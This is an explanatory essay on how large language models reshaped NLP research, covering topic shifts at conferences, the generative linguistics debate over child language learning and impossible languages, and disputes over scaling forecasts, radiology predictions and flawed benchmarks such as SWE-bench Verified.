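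Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics. He thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month, and he called his reaction a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, planned to show his group that GPT-3 was a "party trick" by giving it logic questions it would fail. After several attempts, he had to tell them that it was much more than that. Their accounts deserve some trust because both men were conceding something that lowered the value of their own past work, but Callison-Burch's month was an estimate, not an experimental result.

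ChatGPT affected far more people. McCoy said that researchers often lose a project to a faster rival, but that ChatGPT did this to "entire types of research". Potts used to work on classifying sentences by whether they express a positive or negative emotion, and he said this question had since become peripheral. At EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, held a week after ChatGPT's release, Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI heard someone ask whether it would be the last NLP conference.

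Doctoral students had the least protection. Some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student at Pennsylvania, said that those who had already started their dissertations "had to pivot hard". Nobody he knew quit, but he noticed some "quiet quitting". One of Mooney's students considered leaving because the important work seemed to be happening in industry. Researchers in industry were affected too. Days after Nazneen Rajani gave a keynote at EMNLP, her manager at the AI company Hugging Face told her that the company had fired part of its research team and that the rest would have to work on either building language models or training them to follow instructions. Rajani worked on the training, and said that this later helped her raise money for her own company.

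Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, lost much of their purpose. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen dropped a plan for a new one because testing GPT-3, a private product, seemed to her like "product testing for free". One participant in interviews by Gururaja and colleagues said that researchers had spent about 20 years improving programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, whereas models now mastered most new benchmarks within a few years or even months. The participant also said that "classification was solved" in 2020. When asked what "solved" meant, most participants said that researchers can solve a dataset but rarely, if ever, the problem behind it.

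### What the conference papers show

In *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) measured how topics at EMNLP changed. They took 748 papers from each year from 2020 to 2025, used an LLM to extract the contributions claimed in each abstract, and grouped similar claims. In 2020, 5.1% of the papers (about 38) contributed something to parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In 2025, 0.1% did (one paper). Translation, dialogue and question answering each lost about four percentage points, while work on AI agents became ten times as common.

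About 70% of the decline in parsing research had happened by the 2022 conference, whose papers predate ChatGPT, so it was more gradual than the interviews suggest. Karimov and colleagues also warn that a decline in separate work on parsing doesn't mean anyone has solved it. Parsers still make mistakes. One likely reason for the decline is that people mostly wanted parsers as components of other programs, and a network that works directly on text doesn't need one.

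A topic can also shrink as a share of the field without losing any researchers. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted keywords at ACL, the field's main conference. Papers about "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, while those about neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been roughly flat since 2022. In their data, ACL nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025, so translation's share fell by almost two-thirds. These figures suggest that the share fell because newcomers worked on other topics, not because translation researchers left.

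The prediction that NLP conferences would end was wrong. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, reports that ACL and its sister venues published over 8,700 papers in 2025, compared with about 975 in 2015. But among 4,181 authors already established in NLP by 2020, the share of papers at these venues fell from about 80% to 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine learning conferences reached 31%. Newcomers also shifted toward general conferences. Jurgens estimates that an NLP paper at a general conference gets 75% to 118% more citations than a similar paper at an NLP venue, so ambitious researchers have a reason to publish there even if they don't change topic.

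His data also offer weak evidence of how many people left. He began with 5,403 established authors and removed 1,222 (23%) who had published no NLP papers from 2021 onwards at the venues he tracked. Some may have given up when their topics disappeared, but students also normally graduate and stop publishing, and he gives no figure from an earlier period for comparison. None of these three studies tracks jobs or grants, so the evidence about those is mostly anecdotal.

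### The translation scare of 2005

Researchers in machine translation had a similar shock in 2005. According to Saphra and colleagues, Franz Och of Google showed a workshop that translations kept improving as he trained a language model on more text, eventually more than a trillion words. His model only counted short sequences of words, and each doubling of the text improved accuracy by the same amount. One of Saphra's co-authors was in the audience and remembers professors worrying about grant applications they had already submitted, and students about unfinished dissertations.

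Large commercial systems then led the rankings for translation into English for several years. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly, thanks largely to a program that could train big language models with far fewer computing resources. Saphra and colleagues take this as encouragement for researchers who can't afford to train LLMs. However, the recovery took eight years, longer than a doctorate, so it came too late for most of the students who had been in the room. The comparison is also imperfect because Och's result threatened one task, while LLMs took over many at once. Saphra and colleagues also acknowledge that the computing power used for LLMs has grown much faster than hardware prices have fallen.

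The episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a limit on LLMs will bring an old topic back. Och's method reached a limit, and neural networks replaced it between 2014 and 2016, but they used even less explicit knowledge of grammar than it had. Saphra and colleagues write that the work of that period on adding syntax and semantics to translation programs led to no lasting inventions. A linguist who predicted in 2005 that counting word sequences would stop working would have been right, but wrong if they had also expected methods based on explicit grammar to replace it.

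Researchers can also expect limits for reasons unrelated to their own topics. Participants told Gururaja and colleagues that the field moves in cycles. After a breakthrough, people rush to apply the new method to every task, until the easy gains run out and they turn to its flaws and to alternatives. Someone who had lived through two or three cycles could reasonably expect LLMs to follow the same pattern. Some participants thought this cycle was different, though, because the field had concentrated on fewer methods than ever. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT.

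### Were the displaced more pessimistic?

The researchers who told Quanta Magazine about the greatest shocks generally thought highly of the models. This makes sense, because only a model that works can make a dissertation pointless. Callison-Burch had a crisis because he believed what he saw GPT-3 do. Rogers, by contrast, said she wasn't concerned about the field because "I don't think we've actually solved the problem", and that the only reason to be upset would be thinking that language is "done". Her opinion may be why she is calm, or it may appeal to her partly because it is reassuring.

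Displacement made some people pessimistic about NLP, but that is different from expecting LLMs to fail. The computational linguist Phil Resnik, for example, argued in his July 2026 ACL keynote that the field was suffering a "success catastrophe", as Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* reports. He blamed the commercial success of LLMs for throwing the research community out of balance.

Samuel Bowman and Julian Michael both left academic NLP. Bowman joined Anthropic, and Michael went on to lead a laboratory for AI safety and evaluation at Scale AI. Michael told Quanta that NLP would become irrelevant if it didn't adapt, and that to some extent it already had, though he found this hard to say. Bowman recalled checking results that teams had submitted to a public leaderboard and noticing how many of the improvements came from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Both now have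 employers who benefit from confidence in LLMs, but they had disagreed with the critics in print earlier, Michael in his 2020 reply to the octopus argument and Bowman in his 2021 paper on underclaiming. Their new jobs therefore can't have created these opinions, though they might make them harder to give up.

Emily Bender's criticism also predates ChatGPT. She told Quanta that the shift towards using chatbots for whole tasks was "a dead end", but she and Koller had published the octopus argument more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the shock of 2022 doesn't explain her view. Her long-standing stake in grammars, her area of expertise, might. She later gained another stake when her criticism made her widely known. Between January and June 2023 she counted only five working days on which no journalist contacted her. Nobody can score "a dead end" as a forecast, because it specifies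 no task or date. Rogers's remark describes the present state of the field, so it isn't a forecast either.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues including Rogers, reports a survey completed by 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. About 71% of respondents denied that current LLM-based systems are intelligent. The figure was 86% among computational linguists, whose older methods had been displaced the most. It was 77% among senior researchers, whereas 56% of students accepted that the systems are intelligent. But students also had dissertations at risk, so they should not have been the most favourable group if fear of displacement were the main cause of the denials.

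These answers concern current systems, but Højer and colleagues also asked whether future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent. About 60% said no, and this time there were no significant differences between fields or career stages. This is only weak evidence against the idea that displaced researchers predict limits more often, because "intelligent" is a vague term and some groups were so small that the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

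The 16% of respondents who said one of their goals was to create intelligent technology were more likely to consider LLMs intelligent, both now and in the future. The association was modest, about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Having a stake in the optimistic view may have influenced their judgment, or people may be more willing to work towards something they think is possible.

NLP researchers as a whole don't seem to have become more skeptical of LLMs. In the 2022 survey, they split evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. By early 2025, only about a third of Højer and colleagues' respondents listed understanding as something current systems lack. However, the two surveys asked different questions, and respondents to the later one ticked items sparingly, with almost half not listing a physical body as something ChatGPT lacks.

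### Why interviews cannot settle the cause

Interviews mostly reach people who stayed in the field. Gururaja and colleagues acknowledge that their 26 participants had persisted and succeeded in it. Their interviews would overstate researchers' support for LLMs if the most bitter had left, and understate it if the most enthusiastic had gone to AI companies. Dugan's report that nobody he knew had quit has the same weakness, because he stayed too.

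Memory is another problem. Rajani, who was Mooney's student in 2017, recalls that Mooney shrugged at the transformer paper while she and others in the reading group saw it as a turning point. She may be right, but she was speaking after the outcome was known. The journalist who wrote the oral history also wasn't trying to test explanations. He says in Curious For Living's *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (2025) that he wanted "the personal stuff" rather than results and findings. Even an honest interviewee may not know why they hold an opinion. Someone who distrusts LLMs because they lost a grant can give the same technical reasons as someone who distrusts them because the models failed a test.

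Dated forecasts from the same people before and after a job change would be better evidence. Researchers could subtract the change in forecasts among those who stayed from the change among those who moved, much as Azoulay and colleagues did with subfields that had lost a star scientist.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2021 one group of academics put the chance of a model passing some test by 2026 at 30%, while another group, who later joined AI companies, put it at 50%. By 2023, after the second group had moved, the estimates were 50% and 75%. The gap was already 20 points before anyone moved, so the move accounts for at most 5 of the 25 points in 2023, though someone who looked only at that year might attribute the whole gap to the employers. Bowman's and Michael's early papers suggest that at least some of the real gap also existed before anyone moved.

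Any remaining effect would need interpretation, because employees of AI companies see models before the public does. If their forecasts became more accurate as well as more optimistic after the move, they had probably learned something. If only their optimism increased, the employer's influence would be a better explanation. Researchers could apply the same method to displacement, since parsing had largely disappeared from EMNLP by 2022 while other topics lasted longer. They would have to compare forecasts about something outside everyone's field, such as video generation, so that a parsing expert's knowledge of parsing didn't affect the result.

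## Generative linguistics and what language models can learn, 2023–2026

Language models had taken over research topics from NLP researchers, and they also threatened a theory held by generative linguists. Noam Chomsky, who founded generative linguistics, argued that children hear too little language to learn grammar without an innate capacity for it. If a machine with no built-in knowledge of grammar learned English grammar from as little language as a child hears, his argument would be much weaker.

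### The argument from limited input

Linguists call this argument the poverty of the stimulus, and they usually illustrate it with yes-no questions. "The boy can dance" becomes "Can the boy dance?" A child who hears many such pairs might conclude that English moves the first auxiliary verb, a word like "can" or "is", to the front. But that rule turns "The boy who is singing can dance" into "Is the boy who singing can dance?" English speakers move the auxiliary of the main clause, which they can find only by grouping the words into phrases. The argument has three steps:

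1. Children learn the rule based on phrases and don't seem to consider the one based on word order.
2. They hear too few sentences like the one about the singing boy to rule out the word-order rule.
3. They must therefore start with a preference for rules based on phrases.

Geoffrey Pullum and other linguists have disputed step 2 by looking at what children hear. The conclusion also leaves open whether the preference is specific to language, as Chomsky holds, or comes from a more general way of learning.

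Children do learn from little input. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, estimate that children hear no more than about ten million words a year. Most three-year-olds know fewer than a thousand words, yet they largely follow the grammar of the people around them. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, converted the training data of several models into years of childhood, assuming 30,000 words a day. GPT-2's roughly 8 billion tokens came to 730 years, and the 9 trillion tokens of a small Llama model from 2024 came to more than 800,000. Because an ordinary LLM trains on far more language than a child hears, it can't refute the argument just by writing good English.

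The linguists who make this argument depend on it for their careers, and some of them have discussed that openly. In 2025 the Italian Journal of Linguistics published a paper by Cristiano Chesi on whether generative linguistics was in crisis, along with several replies. Chesi wanted generative linguists to state their theories more precisely and test them on the same data as LLMs. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, answered that the crisis came from the field's limited social ambitions and had little to do with rigour. Ramchand (2025) asked what it would mean for generative grammar to be over.

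### Two claims that critics often combine

Critics of LLMs in this tradition claim that LLMs will fail at language, and also that even if LLMs succeed, their success will reveal nothing about how people do it. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the first predicts a limit, so only the first can turn out wrong when a better model appears.

Chomsky made the claim about irrelevance long before ChatGPT. In a 2012 interview, he imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that runs statistical analysis on endless videos of what happens outside a window. He said it would predict what happens next better than physicists ever could, but would not provide the kind of understanding science aims at.

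In a March 2023 essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull combined the two claims. They suggested that language models might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can usefully talk to John.

Readers checked this immediately. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023) posted an answer in which ChatGPT correctly described John as unwilling to listen to others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that when he tried it, ChatGPT also seemed to interpret the words correctly from context.

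These checks were informal, and the sentence was a poor test. Chomsky had discussed it in a 1986 book, so explanations of it were probably in ChatGPT's training data. New sentences with the same structure would be more informative, such as "The judge is too honest to bribe" compared with "The judge is too honest to bribe people". But the essay had predicted a mistake on this sentence, and on the available evidence ChatGPT didn't make it.

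### Piantadosi's refutation and the replies

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the opposite case that spring in a widely circulated draft. He argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) that LLMs had learned grammar without any of the innate principles that generative linguists considered necessary. When he asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, for example, it moved the correct "is". He also argued that a trained model is itself a theory of language, because training selects, from a huge range of possible settings, the ones that best predict the data.

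He acknowledged that LLMs train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child hears. But he cited research suggesting that models learn most of their grammar from the first 10 to 100 million words, and he predicted that learning from child-sized data would be possible "with small architectural tweaks". He gave no date and didn't say which test a model would have to pass.

Piantadosi also had a stake in the outcome. He had spent years on statistical theories of learning and on the idea that the needs of communication shape languages, and the success of LLMs seemed to favour both. His chapter appeared in a book honouring Daniel Everett, who claimed that the Amazonian language Pirahã has no recursion (phrases embedded inside phrases of the same kind), contradicting one of Chomsky's best-known proposals. Piantadosi called the success of neural networks "humiliating" for a subfield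 of linguistics. He wrote in the draft's abstract that LLMs undermine "virtually every strong claim" that generative linguists had made for innateness, but dropped "virtually every" from the published version.

Katzir (2023), a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied with a sentence that ChatGPT got wrong. English speakers can describe someone as a person "that Mary met yesterday and that John will talk to Ed about tomorrow". They reject the version in which John "will talk to Ed about his new idea tomorrow", because a gap in one of the two joined clauses requires a gap in the other. ChatGPT preferred the ungrammatical version, and Katzir and two colleagues had found that four other models also failed to follow the rule. He added that a later model's success would not change his argument, because it would have learned from even more text. This is consistent with the argument from limited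 input, but it means his example shouldn't count as a forecast about future LLMs.

Another of Katzir's points did not hold for later models. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but can often work it out given time. Linguists infer that they know the grammar and only run short of working memory. Katzir asked GPT-3.5 to think longer about a similar sentence, and it did no better. But reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, often benefit from extra time. Ziv, Katzir and colleagues still wrote in a January 2026 version of their paper that there was no reason to think more time would change how LLMs handle such sentences.

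Jordan Kodner and his co-authors made a more general argument, based on mathematical results showing that no method can learn every computable language from a realistic amount of data and computing. A learner that succeeds must therefore favour some languages over others, and a neural network that learned from child-sized data would do so because of its biases. They asked what those biases would be if not a form of universal grammar.

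Everyone can accept that a successful learner has biases, including Piantadosi, who expected some patterns to be easier for LLMs than others. If any bias counted as universal grammar, no neural network could be evidence against it. The dispute is over whether children need biases that are specific to grammar. The transformer also works well on images and proteins, so its biases are unlikely to be specific to grammar.

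Kodner and colleagues also compared LLMs to jets, which fly without showing how birds do. The comparison is a reasonable warning against inferring the same mechanism from the same behaviour. But a jet does disprove the claim that nothing can fly without flapping its wings. Some generative linguists had made claims of that kind, and Piantadosi mentions a syntax textbook that offers a proof that parts of grammar must be innate because nobody could learn them.

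### Learning from as little as a child hears

Researchers have tried to test Piantadosi's prediction directly. In the BabyLM Challenge, held since 2023, they train models on 10 or 100 million words. The organisers reported that the first year's winners outscored some models trained on trillions of words. By Ziv and colleagues' conversion, 100 million words is about nine years of a child's exposure to language. Children master most of the grammar in question by the age of three or four, after about a third as many words.

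The tests may also be too easy. The challenge used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, to check whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Kodner and colleagues found that in two-thirds of the BLiMP items on subject-verb agreement, the subject was right next to the verb. In the rest, the verb always agreed with the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore get every item right with the rule "agree with the first noun", without grouping any words into phrases.

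Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on transcripts of adults talking to children, and neither reliably learned the phrase-based rule for forming yes-no questions. However, the 8.6 million words in the transcripts amounted to only about ten months of input, and ten-month-old children don't form such questions either. The transcripts also left out everything the children could see. The failure counts against the idea that any network will learn the rule quickly, but it doesn't show what one could learn from three or four years of a child's experience.

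### Training models on impossible languages

In their essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull also claimed that models are too capable. They wrote that LLMs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If that is true, LLMs can't explain why human languages have the grammar they do.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models on about 100 million words of ordinary English and on versions of the same text that they had altered in ways no human language would allow. They trained five models from different random starting points for each language. Most of the altered languages rearranged tokens, but whole words make the rules easier to see:

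| Altered language | What happens to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | Much harder than English |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | Harder, but easier than the random shuffle |
| Local shuffle | "his He cleans bookshelf very messy", with the same scrambling in every block of three | Slightly harder, and more so with blocks of five or ten |
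| Odd and even | "He his messy cleans very bookshelf" | Slightly harder |
| Reversal | "bookshelf messy very his cleans He" | Slightly harder |
| Counting | "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", with the verb's ending four words late | Almost the same |

They measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English, or a control version very close to it, had the lowest perplexity in every comparison.

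The counting language matters most to linguists, because human languages never seem to have rules that depend on counting words. Perplexity barely distinguished it from its control, in which the ending S came right after the verb. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the surprisal of the ending itself, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a probability of one in eight is a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal was lower when the ending came right after the verb than when it came four words later, although the models also learned to predict it in the later position.

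The researchers suggested that GPT-2 more easily learns languages in which words that help predict each other are close together. Richard Futrell, a co-author, had already argued that human languages have this property, so the result suited his theory. The researchers acknowledged what they hadn't tested, including other model designs and languages other than English, and invited critics to suggest better impossible languages.

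### What the experiment can show

Tim Hunter, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted the invitation. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), he pointed out that the counting language differs from its control both in relying on counting and in separating the ending from the verb. GPT-2 may simply be worse at connecting things that are further apart. Linguists had claimed that people find counting unnatural compared with rules that link distant words through phrases, not that counting is harder than putting two things side by side.

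Hunter suggested a fairer comparison, in which both languages move the ending away from the verb. One puts it four words later, and the other puts it after the verb's object:

- counting: "He clean the bookshelf with glee S"
- phrases: "He clean the bookshelf S with glee"

If GPT-2 learned the phrase-based language more easily, it would show a preference that linguists attribute to people. Hunter didn't run this experiment, and he warned that it would be difficult to detect automatically where each object ends. His objection considerably weakens the surprisal result, but it doesn't affect the results for the shuffled and reversed languages.

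*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models find some impossible languages difficult only because those languages are more complex or more random. This is clearly part of the explanation for the random shuffle. Shuffling ten different tokens at random can add as much as log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, of uncertainty to a sentence. That can multiply the perplexity by as much as 4.5 even for a perfect predictor, so that increase isn't evidence of any bias in GPT-2.

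The other alterations are reversible, since anyone who knows the rule can recover the original English exactly. A perfect predictor would therefore predict the altered text as well as it predicts English. GPT-2 predicts it less well, so the gap, though often small, reflects GPT-2's own biases.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* also argues that GPT-2's success at learning some impossible languages is enough to reject it as a model of people. This argument requires evidence that people can't learn those languages, but researchers can't test that by raising children on reversed English. In 2003 Maria Musso and colleagues taught German-speaking adults real rules from foreign languages and invented rules that depended on counting words. The adults learned both, but activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, increased with skill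 only for the real rules. Perhaps people learn counting rules as puzzles rather than as language. If so, a model's ability to learn such a rule doesn't by itself make it unlike people.

Ziv and colleagues accepted that comparisons like Kallini's could be useful in principle, with an LLM standing in for some other theory of the mind that has little grammar built in, the way engineers use a scale model. But they complained that supporters hadn't said what that theory was, and concluded that LLMs currently gave it no support.

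Later experiments compared more languages and had mixed results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-2 could largely distinguish 12 real languages from their impossible versions, but that no single cut-off separated all the real languages from all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that GPT-2 learned most real languages and their altered versions about equally easily.

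Both studies tested whether models learn real languages better than impossible versions of other languages, which Kallini's English-only experiment could not do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-2 reaches a perplexity of 30 on English, 34 on reversed English and 40 on Finnish. It learns English better than reversed English, but it also learns reversed English, an impossible language, better than Finnish, a real one. If people can learn any human language and no impossible one, a good model of them shouldn't do that. But perplexity also depends on how a language divides into tokens and on what the texts are about, so comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons within one.

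*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages from less to more impossible without a principle to justify the order. Kallini's team had acknowledged some doubt about the order, since a fixed shuffle might be harder for people than a random one. The objection makes it harder to claim that GPT-2 matches a human scale of difficulty, but the comparisons with ordinary English don't depend on the ranking.

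*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 learned natural language better than impossible languages, although the researchers had expected it to learn both equally well. Its final loss was 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 when negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even, and 1.81 on reversed sentences. But the researchers trained only one model per language, so they couldn't tell how much the results would vary. Kallini and colleagues had found reversal only slightly harder than its control, so some detail of the new set-up may have caused the large gap.

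The claim of "equal facility" is therefore too strong for small GPT-2 models, which learn English more easily than some reversible alterations of it. But the experiments haven't shown that these models share the human preference for rules based on phrases over rules based on counting. They also provide little evidence about the LLMs of 2026, which are far larger and learn from many languages at once.

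### Attempts at accommodation

Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, another of Kallini's co-authors, tried to find a position between Chomsky's and Piantadosi's. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), they argued that models learn real grammatical structure and that linguists are best equipped to work out what that structure is. They rejected both the view that LLMs are general pattern-matchers with nothing to teach linguists and the view that linguistic theory is worthless because engineers built LLMs without it. Their account gives linguists a reason to welcome LLMs, because it would make linguists' skills more valuable.

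Other linguists have tested whether LLMs can do linguistics. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull had written that programs like ChatGPT "cannot explain the rules of English syntax", a claim about the programs' limits that anyone can check. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2025), Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes asked several LLMs to diagram sentences and work out the sound rules of small invented languages. OpenAI's o1 did far better than the others and produced valid analyses.

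The sound rules are the stronger evidence, because o1's training data could not have included languages that the researchers had just made up. But o1 had almost certainly been trained on linguistics textbooks, and so had learned methods of analysis that linguists took decades to develop. Its success is evidence against the essay's claim that such programs can't explain syntax, but it isn't evidence about how a three-year-old learns to ask questions.

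## Scaling proponents and evidence of limits, 2016–2026

Just as generative linguists had a theory to defend against language models, leading deep learning researchers had a theory that networks trained on enough examples would eventually match people at almost anything. Many of them had held it for years while most of their colleagues thought it was wrong, and ImageNet seemed to vindicate them in 2012. They have since made confident forecasts of their own, and some have explained away evidence that their systems had limits.

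### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Marcus's essay in Nautilus quotes Hinton's advice to "stop training radiologists now" and his claim that it was obvious deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Hinton added at the time that it might take ten years.

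He had technical grounds for this. Neural networks had just overtaken older methods at recognising objects in photographs, and a network can train on more scans than a radiologist sees in a lifetime. He had also worked on neural networks for some four decades, and success in medicine would have been impressive evidence of their value.

Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year, although regulators had approved more than 700 AI models for radiology. Most of those models do one narrow task, while radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors. In a 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, specialists diagnosed 83% correctly and GPT-5 diagnosed 30%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% a few months later.

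AI has been more successful as an assistant. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, doctors found 12% fewer breast cancers between screenings among women whose scans radiologists had read with AI. The estimate was too imprecise to show that using AI was better, but it was evidence that using AI was no worse, and the radiologists had far fewer scans to read.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes his technical claim. His advice to stop training radiologists was worse, because the training takes about five years after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have begun to reduce the supply of new radiologists in 2021.

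### De Freitas and the claim that only scale remained

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play video games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, one of its creators, replied on Twitter to a sceptical article with "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that solving the remaining problems of scaling would deliver AGI, and that philosophy about symbols was unnecessary.

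DeepMind's Gato was evidence against one reported limit. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* quoted Yoshua Bengio's 2019 complaint that a system with superhuman skill at one video game could not play any other. Gato used the same weights for 604 tasks, but it had trained on all of them and was well below expert level at many. DeepMind also compared only three sizes of the network.

De Freitas's forecast is hard to score because he gave no date, and his list of what needed scaling included smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". Almost any later advance fits that list. If scaling means keeping the method much the same, the forecast looks doubtful, because developers soon changed their methods substantially.

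Hinton, another leading insider, made a weaker claim. Marcus's essay also quotes him as saying in 2020 that deep learning would "be able to do everything", but in the same answer Hinton said that this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs as well as a massive increase in scale.

### Blaming the test

In late 2023 Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, presented work she had done with Nouha Dziri and others on what transformers can't do. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on numbers of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. They argued that small errors compound as the number of steps grows.

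Choi told Quanta Magazine that people who do no empirical research asked her whether she had done her experiments correctly, which had never happened to her before. She said it was "almost as if I'd hurt their baby". Tal Linzen of New York University and Google told the magazine it was confusing to pretend that a scientific conversation was happening when some participants had a stake in a company potentially worth $50 billion.

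Tests are often at fault, so it is reasonable to ask whether an experiment was sound. A model that has to answer immediately may fail at a calculation it could do if it wrote out the steps. In September 2024, Yuntian Deng of the University of Waterloo reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did fairly well at multiplying numbers of up to nine digits, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, struggled beyond four.

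That result vindicates people who expected the limit to be overcome, but not people who doubted the measurements, since Choi's group had reported GPT-4's ability correctly. The reaction would also have been easier to defend if the same people had questioned results that favored scaling just as hard.

### Scores from faulty benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after having programmers screen them. A model has to fix a bug in some code, and hidden tests check the fix. For well over a year, companies cited their rising scores on the set as evidence of progress.

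In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. They made up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which inflates scores. It recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, but found flaws in that one too when it audited it later in the year.

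OpenAI deserves credit for discrediting a benchmark on which its own models did well. But an audit of problems that models fail will mostly find tests that are too strict, because models pass the problems whose tests are too lenient. In 2025 Boxi Yu and colleagues looked for lenient tests by adding new tests to SWE-bench, and found 345 wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted.

Such benchmarks can still give informative rankings and trends if their faults affect every model equally. This is the best argument for relying on them, but it doesn't apply to leaks, because newer models are more likely to have trained on the published answers.

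### Sudden leaps and the choice of metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near zero across several model sizes and then rose steeply. Anyone who expects such jumps can dismiss almost any failure, even a score of zero, because the next larger model may succeed.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of the leaps came from how researchers scored the models' answers. If the answer to a sum has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of completely correct answers jumps from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

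Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large benchmark appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made image-recognition networks appear to improve suddenly by choosing a metric of this kind.

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice, since a bank balance with one wrong digit is still wrong. Some leaps may also be real. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, even under smoother metrics, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level. But researchers who want to forecast an ability should also look at partial credit, because it can reveal progress, or the lack of it, long before the all-or-nothing score changes.

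### The changing meaning of scaling

Until 2024, "scaling" usually meant scaling pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Other news organisations reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "there is no wall".

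Proponents also spoke increasingly of scaling the length of a model's reasoning before it answers, and of scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training favours whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI had reported in September 2024 that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the computing power used for either. On problems from a mathematics competition for American high school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

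These gains were large but did not follow from the scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues, which describes only how well a model predicts text. Someone who forecast in 2022 that larger pretrained models would learn to reason this well would have to change the forecast to count o1 as a success.

A defender can answer that the central idea was always broader. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* covered search as well as learning, and Sutskever had already expected special training to help with multi-step reasoning. The new version also passes a test that Lakatos would have recognised, since it predicted that more reasoning would improve accuracy, and results from later models mostly supported this.

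The broader idea is also harder to refute. If "scaling works" means only that more computing power, used in some way, will improve some ability, no result could count against it. A useful forecast has to specify what will increase, by how much, and what will improve as a result.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

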